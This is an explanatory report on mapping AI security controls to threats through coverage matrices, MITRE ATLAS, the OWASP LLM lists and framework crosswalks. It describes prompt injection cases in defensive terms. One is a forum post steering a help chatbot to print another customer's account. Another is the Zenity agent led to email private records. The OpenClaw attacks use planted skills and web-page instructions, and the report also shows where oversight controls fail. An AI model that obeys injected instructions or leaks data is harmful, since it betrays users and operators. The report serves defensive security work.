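# Mapping AI Controls to Threats: Methods, Gaps and the Evidence from Incidents

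## What a map of controls and threats contains

A map of controls and threats is a table that an organization makes for a computer system it runs. Its rows list the threats, which are the ways the system could do harm, and its columns list the controls, which are the measures the organization has taken. A mark in a cell means that the control addresses the threat. A row with no marks is a threat that no listed control addresses, so the organization can look there next. Security teams were making these tables for office networks by 2017, and organizations that deploy artificial intelligence (AI) now make them for chatbots and more elaborate systems.

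A software company might run a chatbot on its help pages. The chatbot uses a language model, a program that is trained on a very large body of text and writes a reply by continuing whatever text it receives. The company gives the model standing instructions, such as to answer questions about its products and never promise a refund, and the customer's question follows them. The company has also installed an input filter, which checks each question before it reaches the model and blocks those that look like attempts to override the instructions. The company wants to know which threats the filter doesn't stop.

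That depends on what else reaches the model and what actions the model can trigger. This chatbot uses retrieval, which means that before answering, it searches the help articles and the customers' forum and adds the best matches to the model's input. It also has tools, functions in other software that the model can call, which let it look up an account and open a support ticket. Tools make the chatbot an agent, a system that takes actions as well as producing text. Somebody could post a paragraph on the forum telling the chatbot to look up another customer's account and print the details. Text that reaches a model as input and changes its behaviour against the developer's intent is called prompt injection. The company's filter checks for it in customers' questions but not in retrieved text, so it would miss the forum post.

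### The terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from conventional computer security, and some of it has to be broadened for AI systems. *Cyber Threat*, an entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers any circumstance or event that could harm an organization or individuals through an information system, for example by unauthorized access, disclosure or modification of information, or by denial of service. The forum post fits this definition. A chatbot that invents a refund policy in reply to an honest question fits it poorly because nobody has broken into anything, although the customer may still demand the refund. For AI systems, a threat is better understood as a way the system can cause harm, with or without an attacker.

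NIST's *vulnerability* entry defines the term as a weakness in a system, its procedures or its controls that a threat source could exploit or trigger. The chatbot's main vulnerability is that the model receives the company's instructions and a stranger's forum post as one run of text and cannot reliably tell which to obey. This one weakness makes several threats possible, so the chatbot's lists of vulnerabilities and threats will differ in length.

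NIST defines a *security control* as a safeguard or countermeasure that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. For AI, this definition also needs to be slightly broader, covering any technical or organizational measure that prevents, detects or limits a threat. A rule that a staff member must approve every refund is a control, even though it involves no security software.

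Controls are applied at particular layers of an AI system. A layer is a part with its own components and owner, such as the supply of the model, the servers that run it, the interface, the context (all the text assembled for the model) or the output. The company's filter is at the interface, but the forum post enters through the context, which another team may well manage.

Mapping controls to threats is meant to help prevent incidents, a term that covers more than most people would guess. ASPR's *Appendix B*, a glossary from the US health department's preparedness agency, includes occurrences that put a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability in "actual or potential jeopardy", as well as violations of security policy. Under that definition, a malicious forum post that a model read and ignored could count. A newspaper would report only an attack that worked, so two tallies of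 incidents can differ a great deal even when the systems are equally secure.

### The matrix and the measure

The company has two other controls. Customers must log in before the chatbot will open an account, and each visitor can send only a limited number of requests. With these included, a coverage matrix for the help-page chatbot might look like this.

| Threat | Input filter | Account login | Request limit |
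|---|---|---|---|
| A customer types instructions that override the company's | Yes | | |
| A forum post carries such instructions into the model's input | | | |
| A visitor poses as a customer to see that customer's account | | Yes | |
| The chatbot invents a refund policy, with no attacker involved | | | |
| Scripted requests run up the company's computing bill | | | Yes |

The basic measure is a fraction:

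coverage = applicable threats with at least one control ÷ applicable threats

With the filter alone, the company covers one of the five threats, or 20 percent. With all three controls it covers three, or 60 percent, and the two empty rows are its coverage gaps. The formula counts a threat as covered once it has one control, so adding a second does not raise the figure, even if it strengthens the defence. Someone must also decide which threats are applicable. A chatbot without tools cannot misuse them, so that threat is left out of the count, but excluding any threat that has no control raises the score.

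Changing the list of threats changes the coverage figure just as easily, even when the controls stay the same. If the company's security team counts only attacks, the invented refund policy drops off the list and coverage rises to three in four, or 75 percent. If the team adds two threats from the supply layer, a tampered model and a compromised software library, coverage falls to three in seven, or 43 percent.

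The score also depends on how finely the list is divided, and a coarser map can score higher while being less useful. If the company merges the first two rows into one called "prompt injection", it again scores 75 percent, since the filter addresses some prompt injection, but the forum no longer appears on the map. If it instead splits the first row into four (instructions in plain English, in another language, in encoded characters, and spread over several messages) and the filter recognizes only plain English, the score drops to three in eight, about 38 percent.

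A "Yes" in the map can mean that a control is listed, deployed or tested. A listed control is named in a policy or design document, a deployed one is running on this system, and a tested one has been shown to stop the threat. Suppose the request limit is in the design document but not switched on, the login check is running but untested, and the filter has stopped a set of trial attacks. Coverage of the five threats is then 60 percent if controls only need to be listed, 40 percent if they must be deployed and 20 percent if they must be tested. Even the 20 percent figure covers only the attacks that the testers thought to try. A coverage percentage means little without the list of threats and the standard of evidence used to calculate it.

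Most organizations build their rows from existing lists, usually MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems and the risk lists of OWASP, a nonprofit for software security. NIST offers an official vocabulary, most recently in the draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which it issued on November 9, 2026 as Special Publication 2400-102, with comments due by December 18. The draft sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and describes ways of countering them. It follows an edition of the same title by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). In a bulletin announcing the draft, NIST (2026) described a focus on attacks on agents and a new index of such attacks, which should let a company cite an exact entry in each row of its map. NIST now calls the systems covered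 "SI", for Super Intelligence, which may confuse readers who know the earlier edition. Because the taxonomy classifies attacks, a company would still have to add other threats itself, such as the invented refund policy.

No such list stays complete. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating. A map that a company fills in once and never updates does not fit that model well.

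### From ATT&CK to the coloured matrix

The practice grew out of ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour kept by MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centres for the federal government. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, traced the catalogue to FMX, a research environment that MITRE set up in 2010 within a working part of its corporate network. One team there imitated known attackers while another hunted for them in the recorded data. The researchers measured their success by how well they detected documented attacker behaviour, so they needed a list of it. MITRE made the first version in September 2013, mainly for Windows networks, and released ATT&CK publicly in May 2015. The public release described 96 techniques, which are methods attackers use to reach their goals, and grouped them under nine such goals, called tactics.

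Security teams began to colour in the grid, which has goals across the top and techniques beneath them. A practitioner's guide by cyberwardog (2017) explained how to paste the matrix into Excel, give each technique a detection score from 0 ("None") to 5 ("Excellent") and colour the cells automatically by score. The aims were to find gaps and show senior leadership the team's progress. The suggested scores rewarded good data, automation and knowledge of the network. These are sensible criteria, but a team could give itself a high score without ever having caught a test attack.

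MITRE then built a tool for the same job, the *ATT&CK Navigator*. Its documentation acknowledges that people were already doing this in Excel. Users decide what each colour or score means, and they can also change how the tool averages scores. Suppose a technique has four variants, known as sub-techniques, and a team scores one of them 100 but leaves the other three and the technique itself unscored. By default the tool omits unscored entries, so the average is 100. If the user sets it to count them as zero, the average is 20.

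*Getting Started with ATT&CK* (Applebaum, 2019) gave more careful advice. It told small teams to start with one technique rather than a full heatmap, and to decide whether their detection rules would likely catch it, whether they only collected the right data, or whether they lacked even the data. Larger teams could grade their confidence as low, some or high. When combining several tools, they could record the highest grade for each technique, which applies the "at least one control" rule with three grades.

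Strom and colleagues called coverage of every technique unrealistic and left each organization to decide whether coverage meant collecting data, raising alerts, blocking the technique, or passing a test. Their example is ipconfig, a Windows command that displays network settings. Attackers use it to learn where they are on a network, but technicians also use it every day, so alerting on every use would be excessive and a stored record may be enough. But an attacker can get the same details through a different command, which a record of ipconfig use would not capture.

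The catalogue shows the same arithmetic as the chatbot example, on a larger scale. In July 2020, MITRE (2020) reorganized the part that covers company networks because some techniques were very broad and others very narrow, replacing 266 techniques with 156 techniques and 272 sub-techniques. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for the same part as of October 2026. A team that had rules for 78 of the 156 techniques in 2020 could report 50 percent coverage. With the same rules, it would now report 34 percent, assuming all 78 techniques are still on the list.

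*Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026), from researchers at MITRE, proposed measuring coverage of a technique by counting the distinct ways of carrying it out. An attacker can create a scheduled task in Windows through PowerShell, through the command line or by editing the Registry directly, and each route leaves different traces. If a technique has eight known routes and a team's rules detect two, its coverage is 2/8, though the heatmap may show the technique in green. Rules can also decay or be faulty from the start, but a heatmap that counts every deployed rule still shows those techniques as covered. Research reported by Markovic (2026), in *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps*, found that 47 percent of 14,652 threat detections needed fixing.

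### What organizations use a map for

Organizations use these tables to find gaps, choose what to buy, show compliance and forecast incidents. Evidence that is good enough for one use can be useless for another.

Finding gaps requires the least evidence. If no control addresses the forum post, the company can tell without an experiment, provided its list of threats suits the system and its record of controls is accurate. Keeping that record accurate mostly means asking the people who operate the controls. Applebaum described a tool with many capabilities that staff used only to monitor the Windows Registry, and advised reducing the tool's heatmap to show only that use.

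A buyer needs to know what a product would add to existing coverage. Strom and colleagues suggested comparing products against ATT&CK before purchase, and Applebaum recommended making a heatmap for each candidate and laying it over the existing one. A product that addresses typed injections, scripted requests and malicious forum posts would cover three of the chatbot's five rows, but two of those already have controls listed, so it would close only one gap and raise listed coverage from 60 to 80 percent. Tested coverage is a better basis for a purchase than listed coverage. Applebaum warned that searching for how a tool works often turns up marketing material, and suggested that teams with the means try the tool in a test environment resembling their own.

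Compliance requires records that an outsider can check. The Western Australian Government's *Baseline for Detection Coverage (MITRE ATT&CK)* includes a self-assessment checklist and calls for monthly reports from vendors on their detection coverage. If the standard is only that detections are deployed, such a report can be accurate and complete without anyone having launched a trial attack. Strom and colleagues had said that ATT&CK was not meant as a checklist. A common list still has merits, as Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to box-ticking.

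Forecasting is the most demanding use of the matrix, because the matrix omits most of what a forecast needs. The expected number of incidents from a threat is roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the share that get past the controls. Suppose customers type 10,000 injections a year and the filter stops 95 percent of them, so 500 get through. Suppose also that only 20 malicious posts appear on the forum, which has no controls, and all of them succeed. The covered row then produces 25 times as many incidents as the gap. These numbers are invented, but the table can't rule them out because it has no columns for attempts or failure rates. A company that wants to predict what will go wrong has to find both elsewhere, along with an estimate of what each incident would cost.

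## MITRE ATLAS: a catalogue of attack techniques and mitigations

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) applies the design of ATT&CK to attacks on AI systems. According to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from CyberDefenders, a training site for security analysts, the catalogue began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE developed with Microsoft and others, and took its present name in 2021. A company that builds its map from ATLAS gets a ready list of attacks with countermeasures attached, but it also adopts MITRE's decisions about which attacks to list and how finely to divide them.

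### From tactic to case study

ATLAS has five kinds of entry. As in ATT&CK, tactics are attackers' goals, techniques are methods of reaching them, and sub-techniques are variants of a technique. A mitigation is a measure against one or more techniques. A case study describes an attack, by criminals or researchers, as a sequence of techniques.

Fourteen of the 16 tactics come from ATT&CK, because an intruder inside a company's network behaves much the same whether the target is a database or a model. ATLAS adds the other two. AI Model Access covers the ways an attacker can reach a model, from sending it queries to holding a copy of its weights (the numbers that training produces). AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training an imitation of the target model and practising attacks on it.

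Prompt injection shows how the entries link. PromptRiskDB's *LLM Prompt Injection*, a copy of the ATLAS record, places the technique under the tactic Execution. MITRE D3FEND's *LLM Prompt Injection*, from a companion catalogue of defences, gives the same definition and lists direct, indirect and triggered variants. In a direct injection, the attacker types instructions to the model, while in an indirect one, the attacker plants them in something the model will read. A triggered injection depends on a user's action or a system event. For the help-page chatbot, a customer's typed instructions are a direct injection and the forum post is an indirect one.

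PromptRiskDB lists four mitigations for the technique. AI Telemetry Logging records prompts so that staff can find unsafe ones. Generative AI Guardrails block harmful inputs. Generative AI Guidelines instruct the model to refuse unsafe requests, and Generative AI Model Alignment changes the model itself to make refusal more likely. Logging helps staff notice an attack but doesn't stop it. Guidelines reach the model as text alongside the attacker's text, so they have the same weakness that makes prompt injection possible. A map that accepts any of the four as a "Yes" hides how much they differ, though a company can test for the differences. *Automating Generative AI Guidelines* (Wilson, 2025) concluded that automated tests during the build stage can evaluate how well guidelines work against prompt injection.

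A linked case study from June 2025 describes a system much like the chatbot. Researchers at the security company Zenity built a customer-service agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents. The agent read an inbox where customers sent requests, looked up their past dealings with the firm, chose a consultant and emailed that person the details. The researchers located an inbox that an agent managed, then used injected prompts to learn what data and tools the agent had. With that knowledge, they wrote a prompt that made it retrieve private customer records and send them out through its own email tool. Microsoft fixed the problem and those prompts no longer work, though others might.

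The attack needed every step, so a defender could have stopped it by blocking any one of them. A company that failed to block the injected prompt could still have stopped the attack by restricting the agent to emailing the firm's own consultants. That control would fill the row for exfiltration (getting data out) but leave the row for prompt injection empty.

### Turning ATLAS into a coverage map

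To find gaps in its controls, a team first rules out the ATLAS techniques that cannot apply to its system, such as memory poisoning for a chatbot that stores nothing between conversations. It then looks up the mitigations ATLAS lists for each remaining technique and counts the technique as a gap if no deployed control implements any of them.

Mapping controls to techniques through mitigations saves work, but it can show coverage that doesn't exist. The chatbot's input filter is a form of Generative AI Guardrails, which ATLAS lists as a mitigation for prompt injection. A team that follows these links will mark the whole technique as covered, including the indirect variant, even though the filter never checks forum posts. The link means only that guardrails can help, so the team still has to check whether its filter operates at the layer where the injection arrives.

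Whether a control qualifies can also depend on whether it is mapped to a whole technique or to one variant of it. PromptRiskDB's *Direct* lists only two mitigations for the direct variant, fewer than for the technique as a whole.

Each control also needs a team responsible for it. *Practical use of MITRE ATLAS framework for CISO teams*, from the consultancy Wavestone, sorted the work by security team. Teams that manage identity, networks and buildings could mostly keep their existing controls. For instance, a limit on the number of queries also works against cost harvesting, in which an attacker sends useless queries to run up the bill. Staff training, resilience and monitoring teams would have to adapt their controls, while much of the new work would fall to data and application security. Wavestone estimated that 70 percent of the necessary controls already exist. That estimate used an older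 list of 56 techniques, and many of the entries MITRE has added since concern agents, so the share that already exists may now be lower.

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) turned the mapping into a program. An assessor inspects evidence such as configuration files and scan reports, and scores each control from 0 to 3. ATLAS's mitigations are too general to inspect directly, so Huang, Halak and Kang wrote their own table linking each one to specific controls. The program then rates each technique's feasibility from 0 to 3, where a higher rating means an attacker could carry it out more easily. They proved that under these rules a stronger control never raises a technique's feasibility rating.

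Huang and colleagues applied the program to five open-source AI projects, raised a chosen set of controls to the top score and recalculated. An index combining feasibility and impact fell by 7 percent for KServe, from 198 to 184, and by 18 percent for Cassava Example, from 324 to 266. In KServe, the number of techniques in the lowest feasibility band rose from 2 to 9. The worst-rated risk did not change, because the controls that would have reduced it were outside the chosen set. The overall improvement would therefore not hinder an attacker who looks for the easiest way in. The recalculation involved no attacks, and Huang and colleagues warn that feasibility is not a probability. The program's advantage is that two assessors with the same evidence and rules should reach the same result, which isn't guaranteed when a team fills in cells by judgement.

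### OpenClaw and the chokepoints

MITRE produced a small map of its own in February 2026. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that acts across a user's programs and files without constant supervision. MITRE (2026) investigated four cases that security researchers had reported between January 25 and February 3:

- A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet, obtained passwords for connected services from a configuration file, and took full control of the container in which the agent ran.
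- Researchers hid instructions in a "skill", an add-on that users can download, and showed that it could run code on a user's machine.
- A researcher built a malicious link that could take over the computer after one click.
- Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer used a web page to plant lasting instructions in the agent and then sent it commands from a remote server.

MITRE drew the attack paths as one graph and looked for recurring techniques, which Sundar (2026) calls "chokepoint techniques" in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*. The common ones were direct and indirect prompt injection, invoking the agent's tools, and changing the agent's configuration.

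Counting the techniques covered undervalues a control on a chokepoint, a technique that many attack paths share. Suppose four attack paths use ten techniques between them, and all four depend on prompt injection. A control that reliably stopped prompt injection would block every path but score only 10 percent coverage. Controls on five techniques used in only one of the paths would score 50 percent and leave the other three paths open.

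Real attack paths are less orderly than the graph. The one-click attack changed OpenClaw's configuration through a forged web request, so a filter on prompts would not have caught it. Four cases from ten days are also a small sample, and all came from researchers, who may favour different methods from criminals. The graph is a sensible guide to where to add controls first, but it can't show how often attackers take each path.

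The report also includes a table that pairs techniques with mitigations. It lists 14 techniques, counting the variants of prompt injection as one and those of context poisoning as another. Generative AI Guardrails are listed against six, so a company with one guardrail product could report covering 43 percent of the table. Restricting an agent's tool calls on untrusted data is listed against five of the same six. Adding this restriction would leave the figure at 43 percent, even though it limits what an agent can do once it has been fooled, while a guardrail has to recognize the attack.

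MITRE named no mitigation for three of the 14 techniques and wrote "Still Under Investigation" instead. One of the three, changing the agent's configuration, is also one of the chokepoints. A company that deployed every mitigation in the table could therefore cover at most 11 techniques, or 79 percent. A map built only from ATLAS's links would show gaps for the other three but no controls to fill them.

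### Filtering by maturity

Version 5.0.0 of the ATLAS data, from autumn 2025, introduced a field for the evidence behind each technique. MITRE defined three levels:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked on a realistic AI-enabled system, in a demonstration or in a red-team exercise, where testers play the attacker.
- **Realized:** a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident.

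*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) announced a filter that lets users sort the matrix by these levels. The filter changes both the numerator and the denominator of the coverage fraction, since it removes techniques from the list along with any controls that addressed them. Suppose 60 techniques apply to a company's system, and the company has controls for 3 of the 15 feasible techniques, 11 of the 25 demonstrated ones and 16 of the 20 realized ones.

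| Techniques counted | Applicable | With a control | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three levels | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Demonstrated and realized | 45 | 27 | 60% |
| Realized only | 20 | 16 | 80% |

The figure rises because this company reasonably dealt with known attacks first. It would fall for a company that had spent its money defending against attacks from academic papers. But the filter also cuts the number of visible gaps from 30 to 4 without making the company any safer.

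MITRE's OpenClaw report treats maturity as a proxy for real-world likelihood. The proxy is rough because a single incident qualifies a technique as "realized", so an attack that happened once has the same label as one that happens daily. The maturity level also describes AI systems in general, so a technique that criminals use against banks may be irrelevant to a help page.

Techniques can also move to a higher level. When MITRE expanded ATLAS to cover generative AI, its evidence included a vulnerability found in 2023 that could let a malicious website take over a ChatGPT session and steal the conversation history. PromptRiskDB now lists prompt injection as realized. A company that hides every technique below "realized" will learn of such attacks only after somebody has suffered one.

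### A growing list and a fixed set of controls

MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS site in June 2021 with 30 techniques. The count had more than doubled by version 5.0.0 and has kept rising since. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, by the security vendor Vectra AI, takes its figures for November 2025 from ATLAS's changelog. CyberDefenders gives approximate figures for the release of May 27, 2026.

| Release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies | Source |
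|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 (2.0.0) | 30 | 17 | 13 | MITRE |
| Autumn 2025 (5.0.0) | 66 | 46 | 33 | MITRE |
| November 2025 (5.1.0) | 84 | 56 | 42 | Vectra AI |
| May 2026 (2026.05) | about 101 | about 70 | 57 | CyberDefenders |

The number of mitigations grew from 26 to 32 between the two 2025 releases. Secondary sources don't always agree on such counts. LatticeFlow's *MITRE / ATLAS* gives the same figures for version 5.4.0 that Vectra AI gives for 5.1.0, although Vectra AI says 5.4.0 added material. ATLAS has also moved to monthly releases, so the May count is probably out of date. A company should count from the data file MITRE distributes with each release and state the version next to its coverage figure.

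Much of the growth came from Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense began in 2024. Cunningham and Dotter name 16 contributing organizations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. The phase that ended with the April 2026 updates helped ATLAS update and expand its content, with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. The project also wrote scripts that imitate prompt injection against an organization's chatbot, and planned to release the code publicly. A company can use scripts like these to test a cell that it had marked only as deployed.

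As with ATT&CK, each new release lowers the score of a company that changes nothing. Suppose it had controls for 33 of the 66 techniques in version 5.0.0, or 50 percent. If all techniques apply and its controls address none of the new ones, its coverage was 39 percent by November 2025 and about 33 percent by May 2026. To get back to half, it would need controls for about 18 more techniques. Existing controls will usually address some of the additions:

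coverage in May 2026 = (33 + new techniques that existing controls address) ÷ 101

If they address 10 of the 35 new techniques, coverage is 43 percent. It stays near 50 percent only if they address about half.

The fall doesn't mean that the company has become less secure. Version 5.0.0 added an entry for poisoning an agent's memory, but attackers could already use that technique, so the earlier score was too high and the lower one corrects it. Other additions may not apply, since a company that only sorts photographs can leave out most attacks on agents. Reporting scores against both the old and new releases helps to separate these effects. The old-release score shows whether the controls have changed, and the new-release score shows what is missing now. Huang and colleagues make this comparison possible by tying each assessment to a fixed ATLAS release.

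MITRE also renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation" in version 5.0.0, so a team that matches entries across versions by name could count one technique as two. ATT&CK now overlaps with ATLAS. 三村 (2026), in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, reported that the ATT&CK release of October 13 added prompt injection and the removal of data through AI agents. A company that uses both catalogues has to merge the overlapping entries before it counts techniques.

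### Cisco's criticisms and the 2026 releases

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, December 2025) faults ATLAS for relying on documented attacks, prescribing no controls, and having gaps in content safety and multi-agent systems. The report also introduces Cisco's own framework and rates it "Yes" on all of the report's seven criteria, so its ratings of other frameworks need checking.

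The 2026 releases address part of the criticism about agents. Cisco rated ATLAS "No" for multi-agent systems and tools, which was harsh even then, because version 5.0.0 already had entries for poisoning an agent's context, changing its configuration and stealing data through its tools. The OpenClaw investigation and Secure AI have since added more. However, the 2026 releases don't address attacks that spread between agents. Cisco's taxonomy has entries for introducing a rogue agent and for several agents working together to defeat a model's safety rules, whereas each OpenClaw case involved taking over a single agent.

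ATLAS still lists an attack only after somebody has shown that it works. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because laboratory results qualify for the "feasible" level and monthly releases shorten the wait between a discovery and its entry. The requirement also means that users measure their coverage against attacks backed by evidence. A catalogue open to any imaginable attack could grow without limit and push every user's coverage towards zero. However, companies with unusual systems have to work out for themselves which other attacks to consider.

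Cisco's point about controls also holds. ATLAS offers mitigations, but an entry such as "Memory Hardening" leaves the company to decide what to install, how to configure it and who will run it. In October 2026, Huang and colleagues still had to link mitigations to controls themselves. Secure AI's test scripts are useful later, because they can show whether a control works once a company has chosen it.

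Content safety has changed least, and Cunningham and Dotter describe no work on it. ATLAS includes harmful output that an attacker provokes through prompt injection, but, like NIST's taxonomy, it has no row for the invented refund policy. Cisco's taxonomy has an entry for hallucinations and misinformation where that threat would fit. A company that took its rows from ATLAS alone could fill in every row without addressing that threat.

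## The OWASP lists and the tables that link frameworks

The invented refund policy has no row in ATLAS, but it fits one in OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications. A large language model (LLM) is the kind of program that writes the chatbot's replies. The Top 10 ranks the risk categories that OWASP's GenAI Security Project, an open community of security practitioners and developers, considers most serious in software built on these models. The third edition, *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026), appeared in August. The project reported more than 10,000 downloads in the first 48 hours, which means many companies will be taking their rows from it.

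### Ten ranked categories

Real Python's reference page for programmers, *OWASP LLM Top 10*, gives the new ranking. Invicti, a security vendor, compares it with the 2025 edition. The descriptions below draw on Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* and on a summary SC Media produced in partnership with OWASP.

| 2026 | Category | 2025 | What goes wrong |
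|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt injection | LLM01 | Input changes the model's behaviour against the developer's intent |
| LLM02 | Sensitive information disclosure | LLM02 | The system reveals personal data, passwords or other confidential material |
| LLM03 | Excessive agency | LLM06 | The model has more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs, so a bad output becomes a damaging action |
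| LLM04 | Supply chain | LLM03 | A model, dataset or software part from outside arrives faulty or tampered with |
| LLM05 | Data and model poisoning | LLM04 | Someone corrupts the data or the model so that it gives bad answers |
| LLM06 | Unbounded consumption | LLM10 | Unlimited requests run up costs, slow the service or let an attacker copy the model |
| LLM07 | Misinformation | LLM09 | The model produces a false statement credible enough for people or software to act on |
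| LLM08 | Hidden context exposure | LLM07, as system prompt leakage | A user reads instructions or tool descriptions that the developer meant to keep from users |
| LLM09 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | LLM08 | Flaws in the search index behind retrieval let an attacker plant results or learn about other customers' documents |
| LLM10 | Improper output handling | LLM05 | Other software runs or displays the model's output without checking it |

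All ten categories apply to the help-page chatbot. Its input filter counts as covering prompt injection, its login check as covering sensitive information disclosure, and its request limit as covering unbounded consumption. Coverage is therefore 30 percent, compared with 60 percent for the same controls on the company's own list of five threats. The OWASP list reveals gaps the company had not considered, such as the lack of any check on where the model came from. But like any list with a single row for prompt injection, it does not show the forum post as a gap, because the input filter already counts as covering that row.

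The ranks don't affect this figure, since a company with controls for only the bottom three categories would also score 30 percent. OWASP ranks the categories mainly by practitioners' votes and secondarily by recorded incidents. The ranking reflects concern across the field, so the company can't use it to judge whether its own chatbot is more likely to leak an account or invent a policy.

### A component or an actor

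The list treats the model mainly as a component that takes in text and returns text to the software around it. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* reports that the new edition distinguishes this from an actor, which has tools, lasting memory and permission to carry out actions. For actors, OWASP tells teams to also use its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025. Its entries, numbered ASI01 to ASI10, include rogue agents and goal hijacking, in which an attacker replaces the agent's task with another. Real Python notes that such risks have no equivalent in a single question and answer.

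The chatbot can look up accounts and open tickets, so its owner needs both lists. The first list classes the forum post as prompt injection, which suggests filtering retrieved text. The second classes it as goal hijacking because the agent now uses its account tool for a stranger, and that suggests limiting the tool to the logged-in customer's account.

OWASP prefers the second approach. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it advises companies to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and where its output can go. A company that follows this advice can list its account rule as a control for prompt injection, excessive agency and goal hijacking, but a fault in that rule would undermine all three entries at once.

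### One number, three meanings

OWASP numbers its entries by rank, so a number can change meaning when the ranking changes. LLM07 meant insecure plugin design in the 2023 list, system prompt leakage in 2025 and misinformation in 2026. Only LLM01 has had the same meaning in all three editions.

Suppose the company filled in its map in 2025 and marked LLM07 as tested because testers had tried and failed to make the chatbot reveal its instructions. If someone later puts the 2026 names beside the old numbers, the map will show misinformation as tested. The invented refund policy will then appear to have a proven control, even though no one has tested the chatbot for misinformation.

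Matching entries by name avoids that mistake but not others. When OWASP renamed system prompt leakage, it also widened the category to include tool descriptions and policy information, so the 2025 test covers only part of the new row. Insecure plugin design has no single successor. SecureLayer7's *OWASP Top 10 LLM And GenAI Security Risks And Preventions [2026]* lists it among the entries that OWASP merged into other categories in 2025.

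The current meaning of an entry number is hard to look up because some sources are wrong or out of date. Cyber Security News printed a table of the 2026 list with seven of the ten numbers wrong, including vector flaws at LLM07, and the article's text contradicts the table on improper output handling. Another web page, *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, puts the 2023 numbering under a 2026 heading. The security company CrowdStrike still organized its explanation around the 2023 list in 2026, and DeepStrike, a security-testing firm, found that OWASP's own main page for the list still showed the 2025 entries in November. Including the year, as Invicti does in "LLM07:2026", removes the ambiguity.

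### From a risk to a named control

Security teams have to deal with more than the OWASP lists. Auditors and regulators use their own frameworks, and Chang and colleagues argued that ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and the OWASP lists each cover only part of the field. A crosswalk is a table that matches the entries of one framework to those of another, so that a team does not have to work out every match itself. The 2026 Top 10 comes with a crosswalk that links its ten risks to nine external frameworks.

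In September the OWASP GenAI Security Project published a much larger one, the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), which links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS, the EU AI Act and standards from NIST and ISO. That makes up to 1,275 pairings of a vulnerability with a framework, and one pairing can involve several controls. The project's creator, Guilherme Junior, described an earlier version in *GenAI Security Crosswalk*. It covered 41 vulnerabilities, ten from each Top 10 plus 21 risks to the data that AI systems use. It had a separate file for each combination of list and framework, showing which of the framework's controls address each vulnerability.

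To trace the forum post through that version, the company would look up goal hijacking in the agentic list and open the file that links it to the EU AI Act. There it would find Article 14, which requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A help-page chatbot is probably not high-risk under the Act, but the company could adopt the measure anyway.

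It would still have to decide what oversight means for this chatbot. Requiring a staff member to approve every account lookup would probably stop the attack in the forum post. If a manager instead read a sample of transcripts each week, the attack would succeed and the manager might find out later. Both arrangements could be recorded as "human oversight", so the crosswalk doesn't show whether the control it lists would stop the threat.

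Guilherme Junior's file also applies Article 14 to every entry in the agentic list. If one matching control is enough to mark a row, a single oversight procedure can mark all ten, even though it will not work equally well against each threat. For example, a reviewer has no chance to refuse an action that a rogue agent takes without asking for approval.

The same project offered a coverage score "in 60 seconds". Users selected the frameworks they had implemented, and a web page showed the remaining gaps. This is the loosest form of the "listed" standard, because users never name a control. The site labelled these scores "self-assessed" and let users upload results from attack-testing tools to support them. However, a score could receive the top label, "tool-validated", with evidence for 20 of the 41 entries, and that evidence could include compliance reports as well as attack tests.

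### How a match loses information

A mark in a crosswalk can stand for several relationships. NIST's glossary entry *Relationship* lists five: one item may be a subset of the other, intersect with it, equal it, be a superset of it, or have no relation to it. A table that records only "Yes" does not distinguish among the first four.

SC-28 is a control for protecting stored data in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's main catalogue of security and privacy controls. Guilherme Junior lists it among the federal controls that address risks to AI data. If a company encrypts its customer records, a thief who takes the disk can't read them. But its chatbot's account tool still has to decrypt a record to answer a question, and the chatbot can then repeat it to the wrong person. SC-28 overlaps only partly with the risk of disclosure, but a "Yes" in a table makes the match look complete.

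Partial matches cause more trouble when a company chains crosswalks together. If A lies inside B and B lies inside C, then A lies inside C, but if each only overlaps the next, A and C may have nothing in common. For example, prompt injection overlaps with input validation (checking what users submit), and input validation overlaps with a rule that a date field must contain a date. A two-step crosswalk could therefore list the date rule as a control for prompt injection.

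Ordinary mistakes also build up when someone follows matches through several tables. If 90 percent of the matches in each table are right and the mistakes are independent, every match in the chain is right 81 percent of the time with two tables and 73 percent of the time with three.

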